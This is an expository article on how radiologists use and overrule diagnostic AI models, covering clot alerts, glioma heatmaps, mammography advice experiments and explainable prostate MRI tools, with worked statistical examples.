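Doctors don't choose patients for a second scan at random, so the first row can't simply be read as the radiologist being right 17 times and the model eight times. They order a second scan because the patient is still breathless, has new symptoms, or had a doubtful first result. About 9 per cent of patients returned when only the radiologist had found a clot, compared with 3.5 per cent when both had found none. The eight patients with a clot on the second scan may already have had it at the first, or it may have formed later.

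The second row is even harder to interpret, because these patients had been diagnosed with a clot and most presumably received treatment. A clear second scan could mean that the radiologist had been wrong or that the clot had dissolved. Zhou, Yang and Liu (2025), in *Correlation between anticoagulant initiation time and thrombolysis at 30 days*, rescanned 205 patients in Shanghai after 30 days on blood thinners and found that the clots had completely dissolved in 112 (54.6 per cent). In the American records, 26 of the 48 patients (54.2 per cent) had a clear second scan, about what one would expect if all 48 had really had clots.

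The match is partly luck, because the American patients returned at any time within the 30 days and the Shanghai study left out many patients who had no repeat scan. Other research suggests that clots can disappear faster. In *Feasibility of monitoring the resolution of acute pulmonary embolism*, which followed patients with MRI, only about 10 per cent of the original clots remained after a month. *The Aftermath of Pulmonary Embolism*, a review, notes that how quickly clots clear varies between studies and with the imaging method.

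In the American records, even when the radiologist and the model had both found a clot on the first scan, both found one again in only 36 per cent of the patients who returned, so a clear second scan does not prove that the first reading was mistaken.

Death rates don't settle the matter either. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged, but the share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.3 per cent before the rollout to 5.1 per cent after it, a difference of more than five standard errors. The increase doesn't show that the model harmed anyone, because the later period included the COVID-19 pandemic and emergency departments ordered 75 per cent of the scans, up from 56 per cent.

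The radiologists get little more feedback than the researchers. A radiologist can see at once whether an alert points to a dark gap, and may learn from that. But if a radiologist wrongly rejects an alert, the patient may recover at home untreated or go to another hospital, and the radiologist never hears about it. The table includes only 26 returning patients, for more than 150 radiologists who used the model.

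### When the radiologist's report serves as the truth

When there is no independent way to confirm a diagnosis, hospitals and researchers often judge a model by the radiologist's report, so a flag counts as correct only if the radiologist accepts it. Measured this way, this model's positive predictive value rose from 70 per cent in the first year to 88 per cent in the second. The same rise could have occurred without any change in the model if radiologists had simply become less willing to overrule it. Training the next version on those reports would also teach it to repeat any of the old model's mistakes that radiologists had accepted.

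The problem also affects models before they reach a hospital. Developers call the labels they use to train and test a model the "ground truth". Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023), in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, point out that the phrase ordinarily means information known to be true from objective evidence, though in radiology it often means an expert's opinion.

The same researchers had seen the consequences at Urbanside, the hospital where they studied the nodule and bone-age tools. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf followed 23 managers, most of them practising radiologists, as they evaluated five AI tools over 11 months. All five had scored well against labels from qualified experts, but none met the managers' expectations in trials at the hospital.

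When the managers looked for an explanation, they began to question the labels. Radiologists estimate bone age with different reference atlases, and the same radiologist can give different answers on different days. There was no single agreed method for marking the borders of a brain tumour on MRI. Experts use skills and routines to handle such uncertainty, but a label records only their conclusion, so a model can match it very well and still be wrong.

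Blood clots are a better case than bone age, because a clot is either there or not. A large clot in a main artery is hard to dispute. But experts can disagree about whether a tiny gap in the contrast dye in one of the outermost branches is a clot, so reports on such scans are the least reliable standard for judging a model.

### An experiment with a separate panel

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked five chest specialists to examine 324 patients' chest X-rays and medical histories, and used their judgements as the truth instead of the participants' own reports. They counted an abnormality as present if the average of the specialists' probability estimates was above 50 per cent. This is still only expert opinion, but they chose it because most chest abnormalities have no definitive test, and doctors order further tests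 mainly for patients they already suspect are ill.

Another 227 radiologists then assessed X-rays from the same set, with or without the model's output and with or without the patient's history, and gave a probability for each abnormality. The model gave only probabilities, without a mark or heatmap, so the radiologists had no particular spot to check. For that reason, and because it used X-rays rather than CT, the experiment is an imperfect guide to the clot alerts.

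The model was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When they could see its output, their answers moved towards it, but on average they didn't become more accurate. The output helped them when the model gave an abnormality a probability close to zero, but made them less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the range. Seeing the patient's history did reduce their average error by 4 per cent.

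Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a formula for how people combine two opinions. It uses odds, which are the probability that the patient has the disease divided by the probability that he doesn't. It also uses the model's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the model's output is among patients with the disease than among those without it:

log(new odds) = *d* × log(radiologist's own odds) + *b* × log(likelihood ratio)

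Someone who combined the opinions perfectly would have *d* = 1 and *b* = 1, and would calculate the likelihood ratio only among patients whose X-rays look the same to her, to avoid counting twice what she and the model can both see. The formula that best fitted the radiologists' answers had *d* = 0.88 and *b* = 0.26, with a likelihood ratio that ignored their own reading. They gave the model too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect, and treated its opinion as independent of theirs.

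These results offer some support for the idea that radiologists in the clot study learned. If they began by giving the model too little weight, some of their early rejections were probably mistakes, and accepting more flags later would have been an improvement. But the experiment didn't follow anyone over years of using a model.

### When both readers can make the same mistake

Suppose 1,000 patients are scanned for clots and 100 of them have a clot. A radiologist and a model each find 90 of the 100, and each wrongly reports a clot in 45 of the other 900 patients. The radiologist therefore reports clots in 135 patients, of whom 90 have one. Before anyone looks at the model's output, a patient with a clot reported by the radiologist has a 67 per cent chance of having one.

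If their errors are unrelated, agreement is very strong evidence. Both will find the same clot in about 81 cases. Each gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of the healthy patients, so both will give one for 5 per cent of that 5 per cent, or about two people. When they agree that there is a clot, they are right 97 per cent of the time.

Now suppose all the false alarms have the same cause. In 90 of the healthy patients, the dye has mixed badly with the blood and left a dark patch that looks like a clot. The radiologist and the model each mistake the patch for a clot half the time, so each still gives 45 false alarms. In about 22 patients, they both make the mistake. When they agree on a clot, they are now right only 78 per cent of the time (81 out of about 103). Their separate accuracy hasn't changed, so the difference wouldn't show up in published figures for sensitivity and specificity.

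The radiologists' formula gives a probability of about 80 per cent in both situations. The radiologist's own odds are 2 to 1, and the model's likelihood ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.05, or 18. In the first situation, 80 per cent is far too low. In the second, it is nearly right, because giving the model too little weight mostly makes up for counting the same evidence twice. A radiologist who always gives the model the same weight can't be right in both situations, and she usually doesn't know which one she is in.

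Ignoring the overlap can even lead a radiologist to revise a probability in the wrong direction. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have an abnormality, and the model gives one woman a 30 per cent probability of having it. Taken alone, that is a reason for more suspicion. But the radiologist has already seen a shadow on her X-ray and put the probability at 60 per cent. If the model usually gives 70 per cent to patients with such a shadow, its 30 per cent is a reason to lower that estimate. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that ignoring the overlap moved radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5 per cent of assessments.

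They conclude that it is usually better to let either the radiologist or the model decide a case alone than to show the radiologist the model's output. They add that this could change if radiologists were trained to combine the model's opinion with their own correctly. Such training would be difficult with an opaque model, because radiologists can't see which features of the image both they and the model rely on.

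The overlap matters most in unusual cases. Some people born with a single working heart chamber have had surgery that sends blood from the veins straight to the lungs, and dye often mixes unevenly in their arteries. Suppose 100 such patients are scanned, and ten have a clot while the other 90 have the misleading dark patch. With the same error rates as before, the radiologist and the model would agree on a clot in about 31 patients, only eight of whom would have one. A radiologist who knows about the operation can allow for the patch, ask for another scan with the dye timed differently, or order an ultrasound of the patient's legs, where many of these clots form. A clot there would be better evidence than the model's agreement, because badly mixed dye in the lungs couldn't have caused it.

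## Brain tumour grading on MRI: whether heatmaps help doctors catch errors

Radiologists in the clot study could open a heatmap with each alert, but the hospital records can't show whether the heatmaps helped them notice the model's mistakes. To find out, researchers need doctors to judge the same scan before and after seeing the heatmap. *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024) reports such judgements from 35 neurosurgeons and trainees in Canada, who graded brain tumours on MRI.

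The tumours were gliomas, which grow from the brain's supporting cells. The doctors had to distinguish grade IV, or glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, from grades II and III. The reference standard was a pathologist's examination of the tissue. The likely grade helps a surgeon decide whether to remove as much of the tumour as possible, take a biopsy or wait. On MRI, injected dye leaks into most glioblastomas and makes a ragged rim look bright around a dark core of dead tissue, while lower-grade tumours often show neither.

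Surgeons can see the tumour without a model's help, but they need to know what it is. The breast radiologists in the field study were in a similar position, since they had to judge abnormalities they could already see.

### How software makes a heatmap

Jin and colleagues made their heatmaps with SmoothGrad, which calculates how much the model's score for its answer would change if one point in the scan became very slightly brighter. If one extra unit of brightness would raise the score by 0.002, the slope at that point is 0.002. The calculation that adjusts a network's parameters during training can also give the slope at every image point in one pass, so the software doesn't have to test millions of points in turn.

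A map of these slopes tends to look like random speckle, because tiny changes in brightness can make the slope at a point jump up or down. SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to the scan, calculates the slopes again, repeats this on many noisy copies and averages the results:

heat at point *i* = (1/*n*) × (sum of ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ over *n* noisy copies)

Here *x*ᵢ is the brightness of point *i*. Suppose point A has slopes of 0.9, −0.7, 0.1, −0.4 and 0.2 in five copies, and point B has slopes of 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. Point A looks more important if we consider only the first copy. But its average slope is only 0.02, while point B's is 0.5, so point B gets the strong colour.

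The finished heatmap shows where small changes in brightness would affect the score most. It doesn't show which feature there matters, so colour on the rim of a tumour might reflect the leaked dye, the ragged shape or something doctors have no word for. It also doesn't show why that feature should point to one grade over another. If the rim is already so bright that slightly more or less brightness makes no difference to the score, it may look pale on the heatmap even though the score would fall sharply without it.

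Jin and colleagues chose SmoothGrad from 16 heatmap methods by testing how faithfully each one showed what the model used. They deleted image points in order, starting with those that a heatmap coloured most strongly, and recorded how fast the model's accuracy fell. Then they deleted points at random for comparison. If a heatmap is faithful, accuracy should fall faster when points are deleted in its order. The gap between the two accuracy curves was 0.33 for SmoothGrad, on a scale from −1 to 1, and smaller for the other 15 methods.

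### What the neurosurgeons did with the answer and the heatmap

The experiment used 25 scans, 18 of glioblastomas and seven of lower-grade tumours. Each doctor graded a scan alone, again after seeing the model's answer, and a third time after seeing the heatmap. Their average accuracy rose from 82.5 per cent alone to 87.7 per cent with the model's answer, a statistically significant increase. The further rise to 88.5 per cent with the heatmap was not statistically significant.

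The model was wrong on three of the 25 scans, so a doctor who copied every answer would have scored 88 per cent. The assisted doctors scored almost exactly that. They changed 44 judgements when they saw the model's answer, always to agree with it. Of those changes, 36 corrected a mistake and eight introduced one.

The doctors didn't follow the model blindly, though. They disagreed with it in 144 of 759 judgements and kept their own answer in 100 of those. They switched to the model's answer in 38 per cent of the disagreements in which it was right and 16 per cent of those in which it was wrong. If they had chosen correctly every time they disagreed, their accuracy would have been 95 per cent, so a useful explanation could still have improved it a good deal.

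The published averages also slightly overstate how well the assisted doctors did, because they count every doctor equally, including six who dropped out, four of them after only two or three scans. The individual results for the 29 doctors who graded all 25 scans average 82.2, 85.8 and 86.3 per cent. Eight of those 29 finished with a higher score than the model, and 12 with a lower one.

To see whether heatmaps expose errors, it helps to separate the scans that the model got wrong.

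| Scans | Judgements | Correct alone | Correct with the answer | Correct with the heatmap too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 that the model graded correctly | 670 | 576 | 612 | 616 |
| Two glioblastomas that it graded too low | 60 | 50 | 42 | 43 |
| One with a doubtful reference grade | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model graded the two glioblastomas wrongly. On one scan, the number of doctors with the right grade fell from 25 to 21 after they saw the model's answer, then rose to 23 after they saw the heatmap. On the other, it fell from 25 to 21 and then to 20. Across both scans, there were eight fewer correct judgements after the model's answer and one more after the heatmap, because three judgements moved away from the model's mistake and two moved towards it.

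The experiment included only two clear errors, and a different pair might have given a different result. The doctors also saw the heatmap last, when they had already committed to an answer twice within minutes and may have been reluctant to change it again. None of them was a radiologist, and they had no information about the patients beyond the MRI. The experiment is decent evidence that heatmaps added little to overall accuracy, but weak evidence about how they affect doctors' ability to catch errors.

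Before each heatmap appeared, the doctors said whether they wanted to see it. About two-thirds of them wanted it for fewer than 30 per cent of scans, and they were more likely to want it when they disagreed with the model. About 60 per cent wanted it for the two clear errors, but only 17 per cent did for the scan with the doubtful grade, on which every doctor agreed with the model. In a hospital where opening the heatmap is optional, doctors would rarely use it to check a mistake they share with the model.

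### What the doctors said was missing

All five of the neurosurgeons who gave interviews were confused about what the coloured regions meant. One tried to work out whether a patch of colour stood for necrosis, the dead tissue in a tumour's core. He decided it couldn't, because the same scan had a larger area of necrosis elsewhere with no colour on it. "A picture is never an explanation," he said. He had much the same difficulty as the chest radiologist who couldn't see why her tool had marked one nodule and not another.

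This surgeon wanted the explanation he would expect from a radiologist: the tumour takes up dye, there is more than one, it presses on the surrounding brain and there is swelling, so the probability of glioblastoma is 94 per cent. Developers have tried giving explanations in clinical vocabulary like this for prostate MRI. Another surgeon wanted to know how confident the model was, how much each type of MRI image had contributed, and whether the patients in the training data resembled his own, none of which a heatmap shows.

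Jamieson and Khalvati (2026) write that most explanation tools in radiology reflect developers' views and lack systematic clinical validation. They therefore asked radiologists with varying experience and specialties what they need from an explanation.

### Faithful heatmaps and plausible ones

The deletion test measures how faithful a heatmap is to the model and doesn't rely on doctors' opinions. To measure plausibility, Jin and colleagues had the doctors rate from 0 to 10 how closely each heatmap matched their own clinical judgement. The ratings varied widely. One resident gave all 25 heatmaps a 10, while one senior surgeon's ratings averaged 1.

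Four of the scans show how loosely plausibility and correctness can be connected.

| Reference grade | Model's answer | Average heatmap rating | Doctors correct alone → with answer → with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma | Right | 7.3 | 97% → 100% → 100% |
| Lower grade | Right | 3.1 | 87% → 93% → 93% |
| Glioblastoma | Wrong | 4.1 | 83% → 70% → 67% |
| Lower grade (doubtful) | Wrong | 6.7 | 0% → 0% → 0% |

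In the second row, the model's answer was correct but its heatmap got the lowest rating of all. In the last row, the answer is marked wrong, but Jin and colleagues suspect that the reference grade may be wrong instead, perhaps because the biopsy sampled an unrepresentative part of the tumour. If so, the model was right. The tumour had an irregular shape, an apparently dead core and the bright rim that doctors associate with glioblastoma, and all 29 doctors called it a glioblastoma. If the reference grade is correct, this is the more dangerous case, a wrong answer with a convincing heatmap, because the colour lay on that rim. Jin and colleagues' main results stayed the same when they changed the grade.

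Low ratings did give some warning of errors. The four lowest-rated heatmaps belonged to the two clear errors and two correct answers, so a doctor who distrusted all four would have caught both errors but also doubted two correct answers. The grade that the model gave probably explains part of this pattern. Its heatmaps had an average rating of 6.6 when it correctly answered glioblastoma and 5.2 when it correctly answered lower grade, compared with 4.6 for the two glioblastomas that it wrongly called lower grade. The doctors also rated each heatmap after they knew whether they agreed with the answer, which may have influenced their ratings.

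One surgeon saw a heatmap that highlighted the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, but not the tumour. He said he wouldn't trust an answer with such a heatmap, even if it proved correct. His distrust is sensible if the heatmap shows what the model used, because a model that grades tumours from the ventricles will eventually fail. But he can't tell by looking at the heatmap whether it misrepresents what the model used. If it does, the model may have used the tumour, and he may have rejected a good answer.

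### Sixteen methods on four kinds of MRI image

MRI makes it harder to choose a heatmap because the model receives several series of images at once. The glioma scans had four: T1, which shows anatomy; T1 with contrast dye; T2; and FLAIR, which makes swelling stand out. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) asked six neurosurgeons what they needed from a heatmap of such scans. The neurosurgeons wanted it to emphasise the series that matters and to pick out the right features within it. One said he spends 90 per cent of his reading time on the contrast series.

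To check whether heatmaps emphasised the series that the model relied on, the researchers blanked out series in every combination and measured the model's accuracy each time. Suppose a model uses only two series and is right 50 per cent of the time when both are blank, 85 per cent with the contrast series alone, 70 per cent with FLAIR alone and 88 per cent with both. The contrast series adds 35 points on its own and 18 when FLAIR is present, an average of 26.5. FLAIR adds 20 points on its own and 3 when the contrast series is present, an average of 11.5. These averages are called Shapley values. Because the contrast series has the higher value, a faithful heatmap should have more colour on it than on FLAIR.

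The researchers also measured how much of the colour fell inside the tumour, with more weight for the important series. If 60 per cent of the colour on the contrast series and 20 per cent of the colour on FLAIR is inside the tumour, the score is:

(26.5 × 0.60 + 11.5 × 0.20) / (26.5 + 11.5) ≈ 0.48

A low score on real scans may mean that the heatmap misrepresents what the model used, or that the model used something outside the tumour. Jin, Li and Hamarneh also made artificial scans in which they controlled how reliably each series indicated the grade, so they knew what a model had to learn.

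They concluded that all 16 methods failed to show correctly how the model reached its decisions or how good those decisions were. The glioma experiment used SmoothGrad, which was the most faithful of the 16 but still failed, so we don't know whether a better heatmap would have helped the neurosurgeons more. However, the Shapley values describe a model's behaviour over a whole set of scans, while a heatmap concerns one patient, so a heatmap that doesn't match them on a single scan isn't necessarily wrong.

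Developers rarely test their explanation methods with doctors. The same researchers found that, of 102 papers that proposed or applied such methods for medical images, 35 per cent had tested the explanations only by computation, 8 per cent with doctors and 5 per cent in both ways.

### Heatmaps beside deliberately wrong advice

More encouraging evidence comes from a mammography experiment with many more errors. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026) had six breast radiologists assess 200 mammograms without help, then with a model's suggested grade, and then with both the grade and a heatmap. The sessions were at least a month apart, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The researchers secretly shifted 30 per cent of the suggested grades by one category, which made them wrong but believable.

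For half of the altered cases, the radiologists saw the advice before they decided. For the other half, they decided first and could then revise their answer.

| Response to the wrong advice | With the grade only | With the grade and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Followed advice shown first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Changed a correct answer to match advice shown second | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

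When the advice came first, the two least experienced readers followed it in 41.7 per cent of cases without the heatmap and 20.0 per cent with it. The most experienced went wrong in 30.0 per cent of cases without the heatmap and still did so in about one in six with it.

The radiologists followed wrong advice about half as often with heatmaps, whereas the neurosurgeons' rate barely changed. Some of the difference may come from the order of the sessions. The radiologists saw the heatmaps in the third session, when they were viewing the same mammograms for the third time and had more practice with the model. The statistical analysis also gives a smaller effect than the raw counts. Its adjusted odds ratio for advice shown first is 0.56, which would lower 36 per cent to about 24 per cent.

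The researchers also created the errors by changing the model's advice by hand, so the heatmap presumably still reflected the original grade. A radiologist might notice that an alarming grade didn't match a heatmap highlighting a harmless-looking area. When a model makes its own mistake, the heatmap and the grade come from the same calculation and may be consistent with each other. The experiment shows that heatmaps can make radiologists less willing to follow bad advice, but it may exaggerate how well they help radiologists catch a model's real errors. The percentages also don't apply to ordinary screening, because half of the mammograms showed cancer and nearly a third of the advice was wrong.

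### Where a heatmap is useful

The neurosurgeons found heatmaps most helpful for showing them where to look. Several said the colour had drawn their attention to small second tumours they had missed while concentrating on a large one. A doctor can check such a finding by looking at the original images, whether or not the heatmap is faithful. One surgeon said that when he and the model disagreed, he usually kept his own grade if the colour covered only features he had already considered. If it led him to something new, he looked again and often changed his mind.

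The results modestly support this. On the scans that the model graded correctly, six judgements changed from wrong to right after doctors saw the heatmap, and two changed from right to wrong. The hardest of these scans was a glioblastoma that only six of 31 doctors recognised without the model's help. Eleven had the right grade after seeing the model's answer, and 13 after seeing the heatmap, although the doctors gave that heatmap one of the lowest ratings.

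Heatmaps can also expose gross errors, such as a model responding to a chest drain instead of a collapsed lung, but this works best for someone who examines many scans together. Highlighting over the ventricles in one patient may be noise, but if it appears in many patients, a developer has good reason to test whether the model's score depends on the ventricles. A surgeon with a single scan and heatmap can't make that comparison.

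Heatmaps don't reveal errors that aren't about location, and unusual patients can produce such errors. The glioma model was trained only on people with gliomas and can give only two answers. Suppose a man with a fever and a headache has a brain abscess, a pocket of pus that often shows a bright rim around a dark centre on contrast MRI. The model may answer glioblastoma, with a heatmap that highlights the rim. That heatmap could be faithful, because the rim raised the score, and plausible, because a surgeon would look there too. The fever gives the surgeon a better reason to doubt the answer than the heatmap does. The surgeon could then ask for diffusion MRI, on which pus usually looks bright and the dead core of a glioblastoma usually doesn't.

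## Prostate MRI: explanations in radiologists' own terms, or a known track record

One of the neurosurgeons in the glioma study wanted an explanation like a radiologist's, which would name the tumour's features in words. A group in Berlin has built a model that gives such explanations for prostate MRI, where radiologists already share a standard vocabulary. Researchers in Chicago, also working with prostate MRI, instead told radiologists how accurate a model had been, without explaining how it reached its results.

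### How radiologists score a prostate lesion

Radiologists score suspicious areas with the Prostate Imaging-Reporting and Data System (PI-RADS), from 1 (clinically significant cancer is very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). "Clinically significant" usually means a Gleason score of at least 7, on the scale pathologists use to grade how abnormal the tissue looks.

Much of the score depends on how freely water moves in the tissue, because tightly packed cancer cells restrict it. The scanner measures the signal without sensitivity to this movement, *S*₀, and again with a sensitivity of strength *b*, *S*ᵦ. From these it computes the apparent diffusion coefficient (ADC):

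ADC = ln(*S*₀ / *S*ᵦ) / *b*

If *b* is 1,000 s/mm² and the signal in healthy tissue falls from 1,000 to 200, the ADC is 0.0016 mm²/s. In a tumour the signal might fall only to 450, which gives 0.0008. The tumour therefore looks bright on the diffusion image and dark on a map of ADC values.

Most prostate cancers arise in the peripheral zone, the outer part of the gland, where diffusion largely determines the score.

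| Score | Appearance in the peripheral zone |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing abnormal |
| 2 | A line or wedge |
| 3 | A distinct spot that is markedly dark on the ADC map or markedly bright on the diffusion image, but not both |
| 4 | A distinct spot that is markedly abnormal on both, under 15 mm |
| 5 | The same, but at least 15 mm across or clearly growing out of the prostate |

In the transition zone, the inner part around the urethra, radiologists rely mainly on T2 images, which show anatomy. Harmless nodules are common there and can also restrict the movement of water.

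AuntMinnieEurope's *What does it take to implement AI into prostate MRI workflow?* describes a 70-year-old man with a 6 mm spot of restricted diffusion in the peripheral zone. Such a spot scores 4 if it is markedly abnormal on both diffusion images and 3 if it is markedly abnormal on only one. A radiologist who reports a 4 can name these features, and a colleague can check them on the same scan. The man turned out to have a Gleason 7 cancer that had grown beyond the prostate.

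### A model that names PI-RADS features

Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Explainable Deep Learning Model Informs Prostate Cancer Diagnosis at MRI*, used scans of 1,224 men who had also had biopsies. Two radiologists annotated the images, which contained 3,260 lesions, 743 of them clinically significant cancers. The researchers then trained a model to find a man's main lesion, classify it as significant cancer, other cancer or benign, and justify the classification to the radiologist in words, using PI-RADS features. Ridley, in *Explainable artificial intelligence elevates prostate MRI reads*, describes an earlier version that scored every point in the lesion and displayed the scores as a colour map.

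The model's AUC for significant cancer was 0.89 on the Berlin scans and 0.87 on a public dataset from elsewhere. Its sensitivity was 93 per cent, with an average of one false finding per man. Experts confirmed 1,080 of 1,352 explanations (80 per cent) as accurate.

In a reader study, the model helped non-experts most clearly with lesions that scored 3, the uncertain middle of the scale. Their confidence rose from 3.4 to 4.1 out of 5, and they read 58 seconds faster. Diagnostic Imaging reports an 18 per cent increase in their accuracy and a 38 per cent increase in sensitivity for these lesions, but gives no significance test for either.

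Those gains were measured by comparing reading with the whole tool to reading without it, so the effect of the explanations alone is unknown. The neurosurgeons in the glioma study improved when they saw the model's answer but hardly improved when they saw its heatmap. The gains here could also have come mostly from the model's answers. The Berlin scans also came from one manufacturer's machines, and significant cancer was common among the men.

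### Whether the named features drive the diagnosis

A developer can connect the features to the diagnosis in at least two ways. In one design, the network first decides which features are present and then computes the diagnosis from those features alone. Suppose it uses this sum, in which each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent:

*z* = −2 + 1.8 × (dark on the ADC map) + 1.5 × (bright on the diffusion image)

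With both features present, *z* is 1.3, which the logistic function converts to a score of 0.79. Because the model computes the score from the named features, a radiologist who decides that the spot isn't really dark on the ADC map can remove that feature and see the score drop to 0.38.

In the other design, the network computes the features and the diagnosis separately from the same internal measurements. It may correctly report "markedly dark on the ADC map" while the diagnosis depends on a texture that no radiologist has named. Removing the feature from the explanation then leaves the score at 0.79, so the explanation is plausible but not faithful to how the network reached the diagnosis.

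The 80 per cent accuracy figure can't distinguish between these designs, because experts can confirm that a feature is in the scan without knowing whether the model used it. A developer could test this by lightening the spot on the ADC map, running the model again, and checking whether the score falls.

The difference matters when an explanation is wrong, and about one in five were. Suppose the text describes a spot as markedly dark, but the radiologist measures its ADC and finds it nearly normal. In the first design, the mistake was an input to the diagnosis, so she should trust the diagnosis less. In the second, the diagnosis may be unaffected. Diagnostic Imaging quotes Hamm's group as hoping the visual feedback will help readers spot obvious misclassifications. That seems reasonable for gross errors in either design.

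PI-RADS also limits what an explanation can contain. If a model detects cancers that a careful PI-RADS reading misses, the model must be using information that PI-RADS terms don't describe, and an explanation in those terms will leave that information out.

### Radiologists who know the model's record

*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with eight practising radiologists from the United States, Turkey and Italy. The model outlined suspected cancers and gave a yes-or-no answer for each scan, without reasons. Biopsy results were the reference standard for every test scan.

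In the first experiment, each radiologist read 75 scans, decided whether there was significant cancer, then saw the model's answer and could revise their decision. At least 30 days later, each received a page of results from that experiment, showing their accuracy, sensitivity and specificity with and without the model, the model's figures, and how many of their revisions had been right. They had to answer a question about the page before continuing. They then read 100 scans, 50 of them from the first experiment, with the model's answer visible from the start.

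| | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 63.2% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| Second experiment | | 69.6% | 76.0% |
| The 50 shared scans | 62.5% | 65.7%, then 64.7% | 70.0% |

The model made the radiologists more accurate, but they still did worse than the model alone. The gap between them and the model was statistically significant in the second experiment, but in the first it was significant only on the shared scans.

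The radiologists were less accurate than the model because they overruled it. In the first experiment, they initially disagreed with it in 181 of 600 judgements, and the model was right in 109 of those. They switched to its answer in 29 of the 109 judgements where it was right (27 per cent) and in eight of the 72 where it was wrong (11 per cent). They were therefore more willing to follow the model when it was right, but they mostly kept their own answer either way, which Chen and colleagues call under-reliance.

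Their counts from the second experiment also show which overrides went wrong.

| Override | Number | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reported cancer where the model found none | 101 | 15 |
| Radiologist reported no cancer where the model found one | 72 | 46 |

When the model had outlined a spot, the radiologists could examine it, and they were usually right when they dismissed it. They did badly when the model had outlined nothing and they suspected cancer anyway. Part of the difference arose because only 32 of the 100 men had significant cancer, so dismissing a spot was more likely to be right than suspecting one. A radiologist may also accept several unnecessary biopsies to catch one cancer. But overall, the overrides reduced the number of cancers caught, because they added 15 that the model had missed and dismissed 26 that it had outlined.

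The page of results seems to have made little difference. On the shared scans, accuracy was 65.7 per cent before it and 64.7 per cent after, a difference easily explained by chance. The radiologists' final answers matched the model's slightly more often in the second experiment (78.4 per cent against 75.5), but they also saw its answer earlier, so it is unclear which change was responsible. Their average trust in the model fell from 3 to 2.5 out of 5, although most of what they had learned about it was favourable.

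A page like this shows a radiologist that the model is right more often than she is, but not which disagreements she should concede. In the surveys after each experiment, the radiologists asked for a probability of cancer, separate scores for the T2 and diffusion images, and PI-RADS categories. Some suspected that the model relied too heavily on restricted diffusion and did poorly in the transition zone.

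That study had only eight readers, and they saw only the three kinds of image that the model used. But the larger international study of prostate MRI, with 61 readers, had a similar outcome. Consultant360's *Multinational Study* reports that the model alone outperformed the readers, whether or not they had its help. Li, Mi and colleagues (2026) offer some reassurance about the opposite risk, that readers rely on the model too much. Their four readers assessed 646 men and rarely changed a correct judgement to match a wrong output.

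### Showing the radiologist similar patients

Baselli, Codari and Sardanelli (2020), in *Opening the black box of machine learning in radiology*, propose giving the radiologist past cases instead of explanations or average performance. Radiologists who are unsure about a scan look in an atlas for similar ones with known diagnoses, and a model could do this search for them.

Just before its final weighted sum, a network has reduced the scan to a list of numbers. The developer would store this list for every annotated scan in a library. For a new scan, the software would find the library cases with the most similar lists. One ordinary measure of distance between two lists, *f* and *g*, is

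distance = √[(*f*₁ − *g*₁)² + (*f*₂ − *g*₂)² + …]

If a new lesion has the values 0.8 and 0.3, a library case with 0.7 and 0.3 is 0.1 away, and one with 0.2 and 0.9 is about 0.85 away. The radiologist would see the closest cases' images and diagnoses, the patients' ages and histories, and how closely the annotating experts agreed.

She could then check things that a score doesn't show. If nearly all the close cases were cancers, they support the model's answer. If half were cancers and half were inflammation, the new lesion lies near the model's dividing line. She can also judge whether the cases look alike to her. If they all have the same distortion from gas in the rectum, the model may have matched the scans by that distortion.

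This comes closer to a faithful explanation than text that only accompanies a diagnosis, because the software compares the same numbers that produce the score. It is still imperfect because the formula above weights every number equally, while the model's final step may give one a hundred times the weight of another. Baselli and colleagues leave the choice of measure open. They expect radiologists to consult the cases mainly for difficult scans, since doing so takes time.

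The library's diagnoses need checking too. Chen's group drew on a public collection of 1,500 scans, and biopsy had confirmed the diagnosis for 1,001 of them. Another AI system had outlined nearly half of the cancers. A radiologist shown one of these cases would need to know how it was diagnosed.

Baselli and colleagues expect an outlier scan to fall far from every library case, which would warn the radiologist that the model had too few similar patients to learn from. The warning works only if the software displays the distances, because a program that always shows the five nearest cases will show five even when none of them is similar.

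A network can also place an unusual scan close to many others. For example, some bladder cancer patients are treated with BCG, a weakened bacterium that doctors put into the bladder to provoke the immune system. BCG can inflame the prostate and leave a lesion that, like cancer, is dark on the ADC map and bright on the diffusion image. If the network learned only to tell ordinary cancers from ordinary benign lesions, it may place such a patient's scan among hundreds of cancers, and every neighbouring scan would then support the wrong diagnosis. The patient's medical record shows the BCG treatment, but the network was not given the record.

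### The case for doing without reasons

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that doctors should not insist on reasons from a model that has proved accurate, because medicine often lacks reasons itself. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked. For London, justifying a recommendation means showing that it fits what the field knows about causes. Because that knowledge is often incomplete or mistaken in medicine, London considers careful tests of accuracy a safer guide.

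Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They doubt that doctors can use current explanation methods to judge whether a particular answer is right, and recommend thorough validation as a more direct way to protect patients.

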